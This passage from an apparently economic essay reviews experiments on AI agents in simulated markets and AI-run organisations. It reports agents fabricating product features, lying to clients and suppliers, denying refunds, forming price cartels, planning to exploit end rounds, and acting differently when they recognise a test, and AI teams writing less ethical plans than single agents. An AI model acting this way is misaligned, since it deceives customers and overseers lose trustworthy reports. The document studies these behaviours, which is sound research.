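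Domestication also produces the traits that breeders want, even when those traits harm other people. Farmers, for example, have bred dogs to attack strangers. Similarly, if the owners of paint factories choose the AI managers that earn them the most, and dumping waste is cheap, they may end up with managers that obey them perfectly and poison the river.

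## Experiments with competing AI agents

When a market selects AI agents for one trait, their other traits can change too. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) found this effect when bankruptcy determined which agents survived. It is the closest existing test of how market exit affects AI agents.

### Bankruptcy in a market for arithmetic

Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money. In each of 25 rounds, it had to solve a problem like (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936) and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents also paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit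 for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The researchers then took the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude rewrite them with some variation, and gave the result to a new agent. Neither the agents nor Claude had information about how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback on whether their answers were right, so no agent could adapt to its market, and any change had to come from bankruptcy or the rewriting.

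The table shows averages over ten runs of each kind, from the first round to the last. The income figures follow from the payment rules.

| Market | Correct answers | Tokens per answer | Agent's income per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | −215 → +70 |
| Charge for each token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | −209 → −60 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | None |

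Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though accuracy itself had no price there. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and get more problems right, and the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Agents that showed their working went bankrupt, while the survivors included one whose prompt began "You are a silent calculator". The market therefore lost most of its correct answers.

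If we treat whoever keeps an agent's earnings as its owner, then owners and customers both gained where errors carried a fine. Where only length cost money, owners lost less per round than before, but customers were paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Exit removed the agents that did poorly at what the market paid for, which was not what customers needed. Customers could have avoided this by checking the answers, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that for many tasks people can't check the work or don't bother.

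The third row of the table shows the effect of rewriting without bankruptcy. In these runs, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors, so no kind of agent had an advantage. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs (p = 0.117 after adjusting for the number of tests), but Claude may also tend to make instructions more careful when it rewrites them. In Price equation terms, the trait may change during copying as well as through survival.

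So bankruptcy may not account for the whole rise from 37 to 94 per cent. The market with fines still finished significantly above the one with random replacement, and it replaced only 0.74 agents a round instead of two, so any bias in the rewriting had less chance to build up. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell even though selection had to overcome this bias. It is less certain that fines increased token use, because the rise was not significantly larger than under random replacement.

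About 4 per cent of agents failed per round under fines and 10 per cent under token charges. These rates are close to the rate at which American concrete plants disappeared in the period Backus studied, roughly 8 per cent each year. But copying was much more effective among the agents. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every final agent descended from a single founder. Firms run by software might also end up with very little variety, which would be a problem if buyers later began to pay for something else.

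### Training a model to win an audience

Agents can also learn what succeeds in competition without any of them going bankrupt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, playing 20 people with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. One training method also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

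El and Zou tested the trained models by having them compete with their untrained versions on new items. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged which messages contained false or misleading claims. The results are for models that had also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
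| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But they did not consistently rise with win rates. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won almost no more often, while Llama's social media posts won more often and became more accurate. Some of the increases were also small in absolute terms. El and Zou report a 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation of the product in Llama's sales pitches after training, which amounts to about 3 more pitches in every 1,000.

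The principals here are the shop, the candidate and the owner of the social media account, and each gained when the model won more contests. The people harmed were customers, voters and readers. The gain in sales was probably real, since people who compared pitches from Llama before and after training preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases.

It is less clear that competition caused the harm. During training, each message competed only with another draft by the same model, and a monopolist could train its sales model the same way. El and Zou did not compare markets with more and fewer rivals, as the study of emissions testing stations in New York did. Their experiment shows that rewarding a model for persuading people can make it less truthful. Rivalry might give firms more reason to use such rewards, but the experiment did not test this.

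### Bidders and merchants

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents bid against each other for a client's contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each bidder knew its own firm's abilities, costs and deadlines, while the client saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor who could see the private facts and count false claims. After a session, a bidder could reflect on it and rewrite its own instructions once.

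The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the averages across all six when their instructions did not mention deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns that contained deception | 48% | 63% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition leads agents to evolve deception, but the bidders were already deceiving the client in most sessions, so deception had little room to increase. Their wins increased sixfold while the number of false claims rose by about a tenth, so much of the improvement may have come from telling better lies or from writing better bids. The paper also claims that deception is stable under evolution, but the agents rewrote their instructions only once and none went out of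 business, which is too little to show stability.

Some agents had instructions to reflect on how to win honestly. With these instructions, Gemini won every contract, but Gemini and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, still made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after unguided reflection. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sign that honest bidding takes more rhetorical effort, but they define the figure as a count of false claims.

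The bidding firm, which is the principal, gained contracts it would not have won on its real abilities, at the expense of the client and any better-qualified rival. This gain might not last in practice, because the experiment ends when the client chooses a firm and doesn't cover what happens if the winner can't do the work. An owner also could not always find out about the lies by asking the agent. After reflection that encouraged deception, Gemini identified only 67 per cent of its own false claims and Qwen 70 per cent, though both identified all of them after the other kinds of reflection.

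AI merchants behave similarly when they write product listings. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each merchant its rivals' listings and some of a product's real features. Under competitive pressure, the models made up features at rates of 63 to 80 per cent, despite an instruction to be honest. This is an agency loss if the owner meant the instruction, because her agent disobeyed her most of the time. If she included it for appearances and wanted the sales, the agent did what she wanted and only the buyers lost.

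A platform that hosts these merchants can't check every claim, but it does see complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a merchant's reputation by

P = c(1 + λr) max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the merchant's current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ forgives the complaints that even honest sellers receive by mistake. The penalty grows with reputation because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same number of complaints implies more lying.

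With their values of τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a seller loses nothing if 7 per cent of buyers complain. If 20 per cent complain, a seller with a reputation of 0.9 loses about two and a half times as much as one with a reputation of 0.2.

The merchants made up far fewer features once lying lost them sales, but only when a merchant whose reputation had just fallen also received a short prompt to reconsider its behavior. Explaining the reputation rule in advance did not lead the models to correct themselves in the same way. A human shopkeeper who lost customers would probably wonder why without a reminder, but market discipline may work on an AI agent only if someone makes sure it notices the loss and considers the cause.

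### Warranties under pressure

Reputation restrains sellers only if they expect to stay in business. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built an online market in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers, and asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. Where ratings were the only protection for buyers, every seller planned to take advantage of the final rounds, when bad ratings would no longer matter. About 63 per cent planned to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity.

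The researchers set fixed prices that made false advertising more profitable than honest advertising. A seller earned $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality item, $1 on an honestly advertised low-quality item, and $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high-quality. A buyer who was deceived lost $4.

The researchers then let sellers attach a warranty by staking $8 on the claim that an item was high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and would receive the stake if it was false, turning the seller's $6 profit from cheating into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a fraction x of false claims, cheating under warranty earns 6 − 8x dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from honest trade once x exceeds one quarter.

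| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The rule helped buyers most, but it also helped the sellers' owners, because buyers bought more when they could trust the claims. Competition alone had not protected both buyers and owners, because a seller that cheated kept the gain while the loss of trust hurt all sellers.

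Lei and colleagues then posted messages about higher platform fees, a debt crisis or a price war in a channel that the sellers could read. With warranties, counterfeit sales averaged 0.0 under the higher fees, 1.0 under the debt crisis and 8.0 under the price war. Without warranties, the price-war average was 9.8, so warranties hardly seemed to help there. The researchers suggest that a price war squeezes margins and makes honesty less attractive.

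The platform still set every price in this experiment, however, so the sellers only read about a price war and their margins did not change. The results also varied so much between runs that we can conclude little from the difference between 8.0 and 9.8, and 8.0 is lower than the 14.0 counterfeits in the warranty market without messages. The experiment supports the claim that talk of a price war made warranties less effective than talk of fees or debt did. The result might be different if sellers could actually cut prices.

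### When rivals stop competing

Sellers can avoid a price war by agreeing not to undercut one another. The San Francisco company Andon Labs has given AI agents repeated opportunities to do this in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run competing vending machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. The Arena grew out of a solo test, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes. An agent runs one simulated machine for a year, handling stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees, and its score is the average of five runs.

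In an Arena round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because they were given human pseudonyms.

All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing a TechCrunch report). Sol's margin fell only from 65 to 64 cents a bottle, and it might also win its rivals' customers. Those customers would save just one cent a bottle compared with the agreed price. The collapse of a cartel may therefore do little for buyers until its members undercut one another repeatedly.

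Opus 5 broke agreements with its rivals too, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* recounts. It also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. (TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both credit Opus 5 with $11,182 in this contest, but that was its average in the solo test.)

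The principal is whoever owns the machine and receives its final balance. When the agents keep to a price agreement, all the owners gain at their customers' expense, but an agent that breaks it benefits its own owner and harms the others. Refusing refunds and lying to suppliers transfer money to the owner from people outside the firm. The agents were pursuing the goal they had been given, a high balance, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they were working against their owners.

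The same kind of contest has produced quite different conduct from different models.

- When Claude Opus 4.6 competed, the agents coordinated prices until bottled water cost $3, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports.
- GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 using clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. This comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by way of Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), and he had an interest in saying so.
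- Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and did not deceive others in the same way, but it earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).
- Claude Fable 5, a later model, was the only one to start price collusion when it met Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

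If Altman's account of GPT-5.5 is right, an agent can win without bad conduct. The drop in Opus 4.8's earnings suggests that good conduct may sometimes cost the owner money, though that model may have been worse at running the business for other reasons. Conduct varied too much between models in similar contests for rivalry alone to explain it, and how developers train a model seems to matter at least as much.

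Other researchers have reported price-fixing in simpler experiments. In a 2026 experiment by Yingtao Tian, cited by Pilgrim and colleagues, two sellers coordinated their prices using strategic advice written by a language model. Studies of this kind often treat prices above the competitive level as evidence of collusion, but *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about that inference.

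They repeated an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith ran with people and published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each trade at most one unit per round, and each knows only its own limit. For instance, one buyer might pay up to $3.25, while one seller will accept anything above 75 cents. Traders post offers that everyone can see. If they find all the profitable trades, the price settles at $2.00 with six trades a round, and together they gain $7.50. The table shows the fifth and last round.

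| Traders | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Trades | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | $2.03 | 3.5% | 6 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

Prices among Gemini's traders were 12 per cent too high. An observer who looked only at prices might have suspected a cartel, but the traders had no channel for making an agreement. GPT-5.4's traders missed a third of the possible gains because they kept improving their offers by a cent at a time without closing the deal.

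Here the owners on both sides lost and nobody else benefited. Each trader had instructions to maximise its owner's profit, so the loss came from poor bargaining more than from any conflict between the traders' aims and their owners'. The arguments about competition mostly assume that rivals will find the competitive price, and these agents did so less reliably than Smith's human traders.

### Short runs and invented payoffs

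None of these experiments ran for long. Pilgrim's agents had 25 rounds, Ying's had one chance to rewrite their instructions, and Lei repeated each market five times. In the markets that charged for tokens, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so the population had not finished changing. Slow processes, such as the spread of machines that copy themselves slightly too much, would not show up in runs this short.

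The researchers also invented the payoffs, and the results depend on them. If Pilgrim and colleagues had set the fine for a wrong answer at 150 units instead of 500, an agent with 37 per cent accuracy would have made a small profit. Far fewer agents would have gone bankrupt, so selection would have been weak. If Lei's sellers had staked less than $2 on each claim, cheating would have paid more than honesty even when buyers challenged every false claim. Payoffs in real markets may fall above or below these thresholds.

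A larger gap is that these experiments reveal little about whether competition protects owners. Most of the agents had one goal, such as winning sales or contracts, and no separate task on which to spend their owner's money, so diversion of the kind that Pinter models could hardly occur. None of the experiments varied the number of rivals while holding everything else constant. The Arena comes nearest, since Andon Labs also tests models alone, and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that they behaved worse in competition. But the Arena also gives agents someone to conspire with, so the difference may not come from rivalry itself.

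An AI agent can be costly to its owner even when it has no competitors. Futurism describes a trial in which Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* had one AI agent run a vending kiosk and another act as its chief executive. Starting with $1,000, the kiosk's agent ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. These experiments don't show whether a competing kiosk would have made the agent more careful.

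Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Retail Systems reports that the vending models recognised they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has said this makes the results hard to interpret (AI Engineer, 2026). A model that lies to a simulated customer might treat a real one better, or a model might behave better in tests because it expects to be watched. This problem matters less for Pilgrim's agents, which had no information about the market and so could not have gained from recognising it. Andon Labs has begun to let agents run real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, partly because simulation results are hard to interpret.

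## Whether markets weed out bad organisational cultures

Most of the agents in these experiments worked alone, but a firm has many members, and their conduct depends partly on its culture. A bad culture can cost the owner a lot even if every manager has a sensible contract. She can't easily change the culture by giving orders, so owners as a group might benefit if competition drove the firms with the worst cultures out of business and let the others grow.

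### How a firm keeps the wrong culture

Besley and Persson (2022), in *Organizational Dynamics*, treat a firm's culture as the mix of outlooks among its managers. In a paint company, for example, some managers might identify with oil paint and others with water-based paint, and each year one or the other sells better. The owner knows which paint will sell better and how many managers hold each outlook, but not which managers they are. She decides how many divisions may choose their own projects. Delegating makes better use of local knowledge, but it makes the divisions harder to coordinate, and some managers will make the wrong paint. She therefore delegates more in years when most managers favour the paint that sells better.

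New managers pick up their outlook from senior ones, and an outlook spreads if people who hold it expect to do better. If managers care only about their own projects, the firm ends up with a mixture of outlooks. Suppose most managers at a paint firm favour oil paint. In years when oil paint sells, the owner delegates widely, and the few managers who prefer water-based paint use that freedom to make it. In years when water-based paint sells, she takes control and orders it, which also suits them, so the minority does well enough to survive. The owner would earn more in the long run if all her managers favoured whichever paint sells in more years.

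This result changes if managers also care about the success of colleagues who share their outlook, because the larger group then becomes more attractive to join. If this loyalty is strong enough, all managers end up with the same outlook. Which outlook prevails can depend on how many managers held each one at the start.

Suppose every manager in a firm favours oil paint, and the owner delegates in 80 per cent of divisions when all her managers agree with her. Besley and Persson's formula shows how often the market must favour water-based paint before a few newcomers who favour it start to become more common.

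| Weight managers give to their group's success, relative to their own | Share of years that must favour water-based paint |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Equal | 55% |
| Three times as much | 76% |

The owner would prefer a water-based culture if water-based paint sold best in more than half of years. In the last row, the firm keeps its oil culture even if water-based paint sells best in three years out of four.

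The owner could weaken the old culture by refusing to delegate for several years, so that managers no longer gained from holding the oil outlook. But in any oil year she would earn more that year by delegating, and her managers know it. Besley and Persson trace the problem to her inability to commit to this refusal, and it arises even if she cares about the distant future. A charismatic leader who can persuade managers to act against their own outlook may solve it, though not always if group loyalty is strong.

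Besley and Persson illustrate the model with IBM, which dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers that companies used before personal computers. In 1980 IBM still had 62 per cent of that market, but its share of the whole computer market had fallen from 60 to 32 per cent in ten years. Besley and Persson attribute IBM's slow response to managers who identified with mainframes. The example fits the model but does not test it, since a firm with a profitable old product may have other reasons to move slowly. IBM also survived, so in this case competition hurt a firm with a bad culture but did not drive it out of business.

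### What a market will tolerate

In an earlier draft of the paper, Besley and Persson (2017) asked whether competition removes dysfunctional cultures. Each firm has to pay a fixed cost before it knows what the market will favour that year. Let H be its earnings before that cost in a year that suits its culture, and L its earnings in any other year, when the owner has to take the decisions herself and junior staff put in less effort. If a share β of years favours oil paint, average earnings are

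βH + (1 − β)L for an oil culture, and
(1 − β)H + βL for a water-based one.

Both cultures can last as long as the lower of these figures covers the fixed cost.

Suppose H is $10 million, L is $4 million, β is 0.6 and the fixed cost is $6 million. The table shows what happens if tougher competition lowers every firm's earnings by the same proportion.

| Fall in earnings | Average profit, oil culture | Average profit, water-based culture | Cultures that survive |
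|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | Both |
| 10% | $0.84 million | −$0.24 million | Oil only |
| 25% | −$0.3 million | −$1.2 million | Neither |

Without the extra competition, the market never corrects the water-based culture, which costs its owner $1.2 million a year for as long as the firm lasts. If the extra competition cuts earnings by 10 per cent, that culture disappears, but its owner loses her firm and the other owner's profit falls by almost half. Customers benefit from lower prices.

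The last row assumes that prices stay low when firms close. In practice, prices would probably recover, allowing some firms to stay. Besley and Persson also show that prices fall as better cultures spread, which makes it harder for the remaining firms with bad cultures to cover their costs. They suspected that a market would eventually remove a culture like the old IBM's, and would do so more slowly where competition was weak, but they left this for later work.

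In this model, competition limits how bad a culture can be. But a culture slightly worse than the best may last indefinitely, as Jensen and Meckling's argument about equal agency costs would suggest.

### Whether firms die of their cultures

Robin Hanson, the economist who defended agency theory against Christiano, argues that firms die mainly because their cultures go bad (Hanson 2025). He compares a firm to a romance. Couples start one when they are getting on unusually well, so later accidental changes in how they treat each other are mostly for the worse. A firm's culture also changes for reasons that have little to do with what the firm needs, and chief executives mostly fail to stop it. On this view, cultures improve overall only because bad firms die and new ones copy the better survivors.

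Hanson gives four figures, without sources:

- Most firms die within about five years.
- The largest stay in the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, for about 20 years.
- Tangible assets account for only about 10 per cent of those companies' stock-market value, and he attributes the rest to culture.
- Programmes to change a firm's culture take about five years, and about two-thirds of them fail.

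Even if all four are right, they do not establish his claim. A firm may close after three years because it never had enough customers, rather than because its culture decayed. Only about a third of plants in the American concrete industry disappeared in five years, though that figure covers plants of every age. A company can leave the S&P 500 because another company buys it or because others have outgrown it. Patents, brands and software are also intangible assets, so culture can't account for all of the remaining 90 per cent. The failure of change programmes shows that culture is hard to change on purpose, which would be true even if it never drifted.

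Some evidence suggests that firms' cultures don't change much. *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, uses one of the largest datasets on corporate culture and finds that firms with strong or weak cultures tend to stay that way over the following decade. Stable differences between firms explain most of the variation in culture, and the paper traces these differences to the time of founding. Rapid decay would be hard to reconcile with these findings, although the ten-year comparison includes only firms that survived the decade.

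The persistence of culture helps the second half of Hanson's argument because, as Winter pointed out, selection needs habits that last. A stable culture can also make a firm fail when its market changes, as IBM's might have done. Hanson could therefore be right that culture makes many firms fail, even if it doesn't do so by drifting.

Two models give him some support. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2023), in *Corporate Culture and Organizational Fragility*, find that when a firm's work is complex, a small shock to its culture can stop the work from getting done. Cordes, Richerson and Schwesinger, in *How Corporate Cultures Coevolve with the Business Environment*, link changes in a firm's culture to the crises firms go through as they grow. But firms may die young for other reasons. *Why corporate lifespans are shrinking and how to extend them*, from the Swiss business school IMD, recommends rewarding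 long-term results and avoiding share buybacks and debt-funded deals. If those remedies are right, owners and their pay schemes are partly to blame.

A bad culture may also outlive the firm it ruins. *Selection pressures on company behaviour* (2018), a blog post, points out that employees carry their habits to their next employer. Suppose there are 100 firms with a toxic culture and 100 with a healthy one. In a year, 10 toxic firms close and their former staff bring the culture to 12 new firms, while 4 healthy firms close and 4 new firms copy the healthy culture. The year ends with 102 toxic firms and 100 healthy ones, though closure rates alone would suggest that the toxic culture was becoming less common.

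### Good agents in a worse team

The members of an AI-run organisation can all be copies of one model, but testing that model alone may not show the owner what the organisation's culture will be. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of copies behaves like a single copy in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results concern Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1.

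They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team in which each agent had a role. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan, in a situation based on a case where American regulators had penalised a company. The team's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another until one of them wrote the final proposal. In the other two, a project manager divided a programming job among coders who approved one another's work.

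Language models graded each consultancy plan from 1 to 7, once as a business proposal and once for ethics. The ethics grade measured how well the plan followed principles that Anthropic has published and trains its models to follow. Across the 12 tasks, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. In the ten consultancy tasks, teams' average ethics grade was 2.92 points lower.

Part of the gap in ethics grades arose because single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earned a perfect grade. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also judged the teams' plans less ethical, though by a smaller margin than the model did.

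In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent. Its most profitable customers were those who extended their loans and paid late fees, and they were often poor or from minority communities. A single agent refused to help target them and proposed fairer loans. It scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team recommended using postcodes to find customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000. Some of its members had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding paperwork to the plan to defend the bank against regulators. The team scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

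Shen and colleagues found two main causes when they read the agents' messages.

The first was the division of labour. An agent assigned a financial forecast thought about the forecast, while a single agent handling the whole problem always considered the ethics. In one programming task, the software had to pick the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, and false stories tended to attract more. Single agents usually added fixed rules to filter out suspicious articles, but teams almost never did.

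The second was that agents with objections had little influence. When some members of a consultancy refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Coders reviewing a colleague's work tended to run the existing tests and approve it. In one run, a coder who had written a more balanced way of choosing articles approved a colleague's version that maximised misinformation. Agents also tried to help one another, so they often added a warning to a bad proposal instead of rejecting it.

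Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and the ethics gap did not depend strongly on any of these. The choice of model mattered much more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy tasks and in the other programming task, deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, but it stayed the same size in the news task.

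OpenAI's models showed no general gap between agents working alone and in teams. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both settings, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format, so its teams did worse at business. For Claude Sonnet 4, the main text reports a large gap, but the appendix describes a clear one only where the agents' instructions told them to ignore ethics.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that set profit against ethics, that their human raters were not experts, and that other kinds of team might behave better than single agents. Their results still show that an owner can't rely on tests of one agent to predict how a team of agents will behave.

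### If buyers see only the business score

Suppose clients choose among AI consultancies by how good their plans look as business proposals. The table uses Shen and colleagues' estimated averages for the consultancy tasks, with both grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Consultancy | Business score, compared with one Opus 4.1 agent | Ethics score, compared with one Opus 4.1 agent |
|---|---|---|
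| Opus 4.1 team | +0.55 | −0.48 |
| One Opus 4.5 agent | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Opus 4.5 team | −0.03 | +0.02 |

The Opus 4.1 team would win the clients. The newer model's team behaves far better but has lost nearly all of the business advantage, so a supplier could lose customers by making this improvement. The market would be selecting for the worse culture, much as the market with per-token pricing selected for wrong answers in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues.

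Shen and colleagues also varied how many agents in a team were instructed to ignore ethics. The teams with the best combinations of business and ethics scores were those in which either all the agents or none had this instruction. When only a few had it, the team's ethics score fell without a matching gain in its business score. If only the business score counted, the most successful teams would therefore tend to be those in which every agent had been told to ignore ethics and none would object.

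Whether any of this harms the owners depends on what they want. If the bank's shareholders care only about profit, the single agent failed them by refusing, and the team's plan harms borrowers rather than shareholders. But plans like this can also cost shareholders money. The bank task was based on the case of Countrywide, a lender that paid $335 million to settle claims of discrimination. If a plan brought in an extra $50 million but risked a $335 million penalty, shareholders would lose money on average once the chance of the penalty exceeded 15 per cent.

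The business score is also a proxy, because a language model rated the written plans and no client carried one out. If clients bought plans based on such ratings, the market might select teams that write impressive proposals, whether or not the proposals make money.

### Copying a culture exactly

Culture is hard to move from one firm to another. A research summary on VoxEU attributes the $29.7 billion that the telephone company Sprint wrote off over its merger with Nextel to a clash of cultures. A founder's influence can also last long after he leaves, so a rival that hires the current managers may not get what made the firm successful.

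An AI team consists of models, written instructions, lists of who may contact whom, and stored records, so an owner with access to all of these can copy the team in an afternoon. A good culture could then spread much faster than it would through the failure of other firms alone. Suppose 1 per cent of paint factories have a better culture, and 4 per cent of those fail each year compared with 10 per cent of the others. If new factories copy survivors at random and existing factories keep their cultures, the better culture takes about 105 years to reach 90 per cent of the industry. This falls to four years if half of the remaining factories install a copy of the better culture each year.

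To reproduce a rival's culture, however, a firm has to copy the whole organisation. Opus 4.1 behaved quite differently alone and in a team, so a firm that used the same model with other roles and instructions might end up with a different culture. When Shen and colleagues ran the same task repeatedly with identical teams, the teams' messages took different courses and their plans differed in quality and ethics. A rival's single good result may therefore have been luck, and a firm that copies the team may not get the same result.

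Fast copying also spreads harmful habits if they raise the profits by which other factories judge a team.

Hanson is more hopeful about letting markets shape AI cultures. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that capitalism could drive enough evolution in these cultures to prevent the decay he sees in human ones. He thinks this might not happen if people grow so fond of AI systems that they protect them from the market, or fear them so much that they pass laws to keep them tied to human culture. A reader replied that the obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be to cut people out altogether.

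The disagreement is partly about what "adaptive" means. A culture can make money and spread without being good for people, as in Ely and Szentes's economy, where machines end up producing only more machines. Some of the laws Hanson sees as an obstacle might keep harmful cultures from being profitable.

### When rivals share a model

Selection also requires firms with different cultures. Hanson, quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, says that cultural evolution needs enough variety and selection pressure to keep up with drift and a changing environment. Human firms get much of their variety from their founders. Li and colleagues find that a firm's early culture reflects its founder's heritage and the racial diversity of the founder's birthplace. If thousands of AI-run firms use a model from one developer, that developer's choices might shape all their cultures in similar ways.

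Suppose an industry has 20 paint factories, divided equally among the models they use. Each model has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of a hidden flaw that ruins every factory using it.

| Number of models in use | Average closures a year | Chance that some factories close and others survive | Chance that all close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 9.5% | 1 in 400 |
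| 4 | 1 | 19% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | Practically zero |

The average number of closures is the same in every row, but with one model, a worse factory never closes while a better one survives. In most years no factory closes, and on average once in 20 years they all close together, leaving no survivor to copy. The failure rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the market is weeding out worse factories.

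If models from different developers share some of their flaws, an industry with four models may be closer to the second row than the third. The results from Shen and colleagues are mixed. On the consultancy tasks, GPT-4.1 did poorly on ethics both as a single agent and in teams, Opus 4.1 mainly in teams, and Opus 4.5 in neither, so a market with all three would have differences to select from. Models also behaved very differently in the vending-machine contests. But in the news task, moving from one agent to a team lowered the ethics score by the same amount for both versions of Opus, so switching to the newer version would not have removed that weakness, even though it recommended less misinformation overall.

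These comparisons cover only a few models, several from the same company. They measure average conduct, whereas the risk of joint failure depends on how often two models make the same mistake in the same situation. Two models could have equal ethics scores but fail on different tasks.

Firms can also differ while using the same model, as Pilgrim's agents differed only in their instructions. Owners could preserve some variety by writing their own instructions and organising their teams differently. But this would not protect them from a flaw in the model itself. Selection can also eliminate the variety, as it did in most of Pilgrim's markets with token charges.

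An owner has some reason to choose a different model from her rivals. Suppose the leading model would earn her $50,000 a year more than another that is equally likely to fail. If she uses the other model while all 19 rivals use the leading one, hers may be the only factory still open when the leading model fails. With the failure rates in the table, choosing the other model pays if she would make more than $1 million extra in such a year. Where a new competitor could open within weeks, she probably wouldn't make that much, and all 20 owners would choose the leading model.

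## Speed: losses that arrive before owners or rivals can react

Markets correct bad management only after someone notices it. Customers may leave within a day, but an owner may read the accounts once a month, and a lender may wait until the firm misses a payment. Whether these reactions limit a loss depends on how quickly the manager can cause it. Boards reacted too late even to the managers Jensen criticized, who took years to waste their owners' money, and an AI agent might need only hours to do the same.

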